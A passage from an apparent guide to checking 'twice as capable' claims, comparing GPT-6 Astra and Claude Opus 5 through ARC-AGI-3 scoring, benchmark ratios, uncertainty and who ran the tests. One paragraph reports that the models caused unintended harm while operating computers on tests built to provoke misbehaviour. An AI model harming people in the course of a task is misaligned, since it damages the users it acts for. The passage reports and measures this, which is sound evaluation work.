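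The second and third rows are the best available comparison of the models because they use the same harness and hidden games. They differ only in reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* explains that a short testing window left time to run Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. ARC Prize tried Astra at six levels, so the multiple of 2.08 compares the best of six results with a single one. The multiple of 1.82 compares both models at "high" effort, but one company's "high" may involve much more computing than another's.

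Comparing the models at the same budget would be better than comparing them at the same effort label. Astra cost $26,098 to run at maximum effort and $40,705 at high effort, so its better result was also cheaper. ARC Prize's table of verified scores for Opus 5 doesn't include costs, so there is no way to tell how the models would compare if each run were limited to $20,000, for example.

Testing two models on the same harness may still put one at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the Standard harness scores would understate what OpenAI's models can do. ARC Prize could settle this by running both models on the hidden games with the settings each developer recommends. A buyer who will use those settings would learn more from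 that comparison than from the Standard harness scores.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a percentage

Before computing error or odds ratios, the assessor has to check that the percentage is a share of tasks solved. On ARC-AGI-3, it is not. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, each completed level earns

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

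The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 0.25 for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 0.01. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

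In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. An AI that completes the first two levels at human efficiency scores 3/15, or 20%. If it also completes the third, it scores 6/15, or 40%, so one more level doubles its score.

Using fewer actions can also double the score. If both models had completed every level, Opus 5 would have scored about 30% by using 1.82 times as many actions as people needed, and Astra about 63% by using 1.26 times as many. The score would then have doubled through a 31% cut in actions, with no additional levels completed. The actual gain probably came mostly from completing more levels, because ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

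The missing 37.3% of Astra's score is therefore not an error rate, because a system that completed every level but used twice as many actions as people would score 25%. Error ratios and odds ratios can be calculated for this benchmark, but they have no useful meaning.

The scoring rule also limits how much performance above human level the test can measure. An AI reaches the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Astra, with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used 51.7% fewer than the baseline on average. If a successor needed half as many actions as Astra, its score would hardly change. But the action counts could still show that improvement, because actions form a ratio scale.

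A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person achieves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public. Its claim that people can solve every game means that at least two participants beat each one. On the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games. If the hidden games are about as hard for people, Opus 5 scored below the average tester with the Standard harness and Astra scored above.

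### Step 2: compute the multiples

The next table covers nine tests scored by success rate, so all three ratios from the earlier discussion of test scores apply. The figures come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | Opus 5 | Astra | Score multiplied by | Errors divided by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (logic puzzles) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 1.01 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder logic puzzles) | 90.4% | 95.0% | 1.05 | 1.92 | 2.02 |
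| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 73.2% | 97.6% | 1.33 | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 63.6% | 57.2% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 52.6% | 57.9% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 30.0% | 64.6% | 2.15 | 1.98 | 4.26 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 73.7% | 74.1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 22.0% | 42.4% | 1.93 | 1.35 | 2.61 |
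| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 12.5% | 88.0% | 7.04 | 7.29 | 51.3 |

The score at least doubled on two of the nine tests and the errors at least halved on two tests, but the odds at least doubled on five. A seller could choose the most flattering ratio for each test and call Astra 51 times as good at reverse engineering and 15 times as good at mathematics, while a competitor could point out that Astra makes 18% more errors than Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

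Astra scores 61.2 and Opus 5 scores 63.1 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines many results, so the gap is best reported as 1.9 points rather than as a ratio. Astra's score of 167 on Epoch AI's index could likewise show how many points separate it from another model, but not how many times as good it is.

OpenAI also tested how often models cause unintended harm while operating a computer. Astra did so in 2.4% of cases and Opus 5 in 11.5%, which is 4.8 times as often. A multiple is meaningful here because it compares how often harm occurred. But OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the ratio may be very different in ordinary use.

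Token prices alone aren't enough to compare what models cost, because the total also depends on how many tokens a job needs. Astra costs $10 per million tokens that it reads and $50 per million that it writes. In the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, its run without reasoning cost $49,791, almost twice the $26,098 for its run at maximum effort, and scored a little over half as much. The token price was the same in both runs, so to get a cost ratio between Astra and Opus 5, an assessor has to divide each model's total bill by its number of acceptable results.

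### Step 3: add uncertainty and check who ran the tests

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If each ARC-AGI-3 score could be off by 3 points in either direction, the multiple of 2.08 could be from 1.8 to 2.4. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with no reasoning but only 17.5% at low effort. This could be a real effect or a sign that single runs are unreliable.

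With per-game results for both models, ARC Prize could calculate a proper confidence interval by resampling the games, just as one resamples tasks for a ratio of time horizons. Until then, it is reasonable to claim "about twice the score" but not "more than twice".

Error ratios near the maximum score are even less certain. OpenAI's FrontierMath percentages match 30 and 40 correct answers out of 41, although Epoch AI's corrected set contains 43 problems. If those counts are right, Opus 5 failed 11 problems and Astra failed one, an error ratio of 11. One more failure by Astra would have cut the ratio to 5.5. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 80.

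If the hidden ARC-AGI-1 test had 400 tasks, as many as the public one, Opus 5 would have failed ten and Astra six. The interval for the error ratio would run from about 0.6 to 4.5, which would not rule out that Astra makes more errors than Opus 5.

Limits built into a test can affect scores more than chance does. OpenAI first reported that Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a multiple of 7, on a set of 20 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns had held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the multiple to 3.4. TNW reports that OpenAI changed this score and four others after publication, in some cases more than once, so anyone who quotes such a table should record the date.

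Test conditions also complicate comparisons of hacking skill. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitGym without its production safeguards or the usual six-hour limit, and doesn't say what conditions applied to Opus 5. Astra's near-doubling on ExploitGym may matter to someone assessing risks, but ordinary customers can't use that skill because the version on sale refuses to write working exploits.

The assessor should then separate independent results from those of a developer with a product to sell. ARC Prize ran both models on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis tested both and found them close on its Intelligence Index and on its Coding Agent Index, where Astra scored 67.0 and Opus 5 scored 68.1. OpenAI ran the GPT models itself on the tests in its announcement. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, it also ran the Claude models and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. Astra won by 63.4% to 56.4%,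 but GPT-5.4 may have favored the style of Astra's answers because both models come from OpenAI.

The independent evidence is therefore one approximate doubling, on unfamiliar games, and two near-ties with Opus 5 slightly ahead. The reverse-engineering result is so large that a few points of noise would not bring it below two, but someone other than OpenAI needs to confirm it. On Terminal-Bench Science, an error of 3 points in each score is enough to lower the multiple to 1.9.

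The results in a long table can also share a source, in which case they don't amount to many independent confirmations. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined in his audit of AI progress, 52 came from one METR programme. He calculates that his sources were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented ones. Most rows in OpenAI's announcement have the same weakness, because a mistake in how OpenAI ran its own models could affect many of them at once.

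### Step 4: look at complex work

Records of how the models worked can explain why their scores differ. The Decoder reports that during ARC Prize's tests, Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra developed a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" describes a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

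In another harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat, track moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs can't show how Astra compares with people. They suggest it builds a working model of the game instead of trying moves at random. Opus 5's equations are evidence of a similar approach, but the two descriptions don't justify a numerical comparison.

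Evidence from professional work is weaker. OpenAI's announcement quotes several customers. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, praises Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions in legal documents. But OpenAI chose the quotes, and customers who compare Astra with a named model usually choose its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They may be right that Astra is better than Sol, but that doesn't show how it compares with Opus 5.

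The main set of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, allows a more direct comparison. Astra scored 53.3% and Opus 5 scored 53.4%, even though OpenAI told Astra to follow each project's conventions and aim for clean code that the maintainers could merge.

Astra also helped to prove a result about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and the proof that Astra helped with, which OpenAI published, lowers it to 186. The second reduction is nine times as large as the first, but that doesn't make it nine times as hard or as important. The result is a milestone for Astra, but using it to compare Astra with Opus 5 would require giving Opus 5 the same problem, budget and amount of human help.

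An organisation choosing between the models can fill this gap by comparing them blind on a few dozen of its own recent jobs and timing how long its experts take to fix each model's results.

### Step 5: write the claim

A defensible claim about the two models could read:

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's Standard harness, about twice Claude Opus 5's 30.16% at high effort. With both models at high effort, Astra scored 1.8 times as high. The score combines progress through the games with the number of actions used. The two models were about level on Artificial Analysis's general and coding indices.

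Each detail prevents a misreading. Knowing the harness helps readers understand why they may see 99.9% elsewhere, and they can see from the effort levels that the conditions did not fully match. Without the description of the score, they might conclude that Astra solved twice as many games. The last sentence mentions what did not double, and a longer version could add that Astra was behind on Humanity's Last Exam.

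As a short headline, "Astra doubles Opus 5's score on a test of unfamiliar games" is still accurate. A research laboratory might care more about Terminal-Bench Science and could report that Astra completed 2.2 times as many of the benchmark's tasks as Opus 5, according to OpenAI, which tested its own model.

The claim "Astra is more than three times as intelligent as Opus 5" is indefensible because it relies on dividing scores from two different harnesses and treating the percentage as a ratio scale of intelligence. "Astra is twice as good as Opus 5" doesn't mix harnesses, but it still generalizes from one result to everything the models do. A company that paid more for Astra because of that claim, and then used the model mainly for programming, would probably see little difference.

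### A checklist for someone else's "2x"

1. Find out what doubled: a score, the odds, a time, a cost or an amount of finished work. If the answer is "capability" or "intelligence", ask for the measurement behind it.
2. Look up how the score is computed. Use error and odds ratios only if it is a share of tasks solved.
3. Compare the harness, tools, effort, budget and test version for both systems. If they differ, ask for a run in which they match.
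4. Work out the ratio of scores, the ratio of errors and the difference in points, and see whether the claim uses the most flattering one.
5. Check whether either score is close to the test's ceiling, and how many tasks the difference amounts to.
6. Ask for an interval for the ratio. If it includes 1, the order of the two systems is uncertain. If it starts above 1 but below 2, the newer system is probably better, but perhaps not twice as good.
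7. Note who ran each test and on what date, and look for a result from someone who sells neither system.
8. Look for tests on which the newer system gained little or got worse.
9. Try both systems on a sample of the work you need done.
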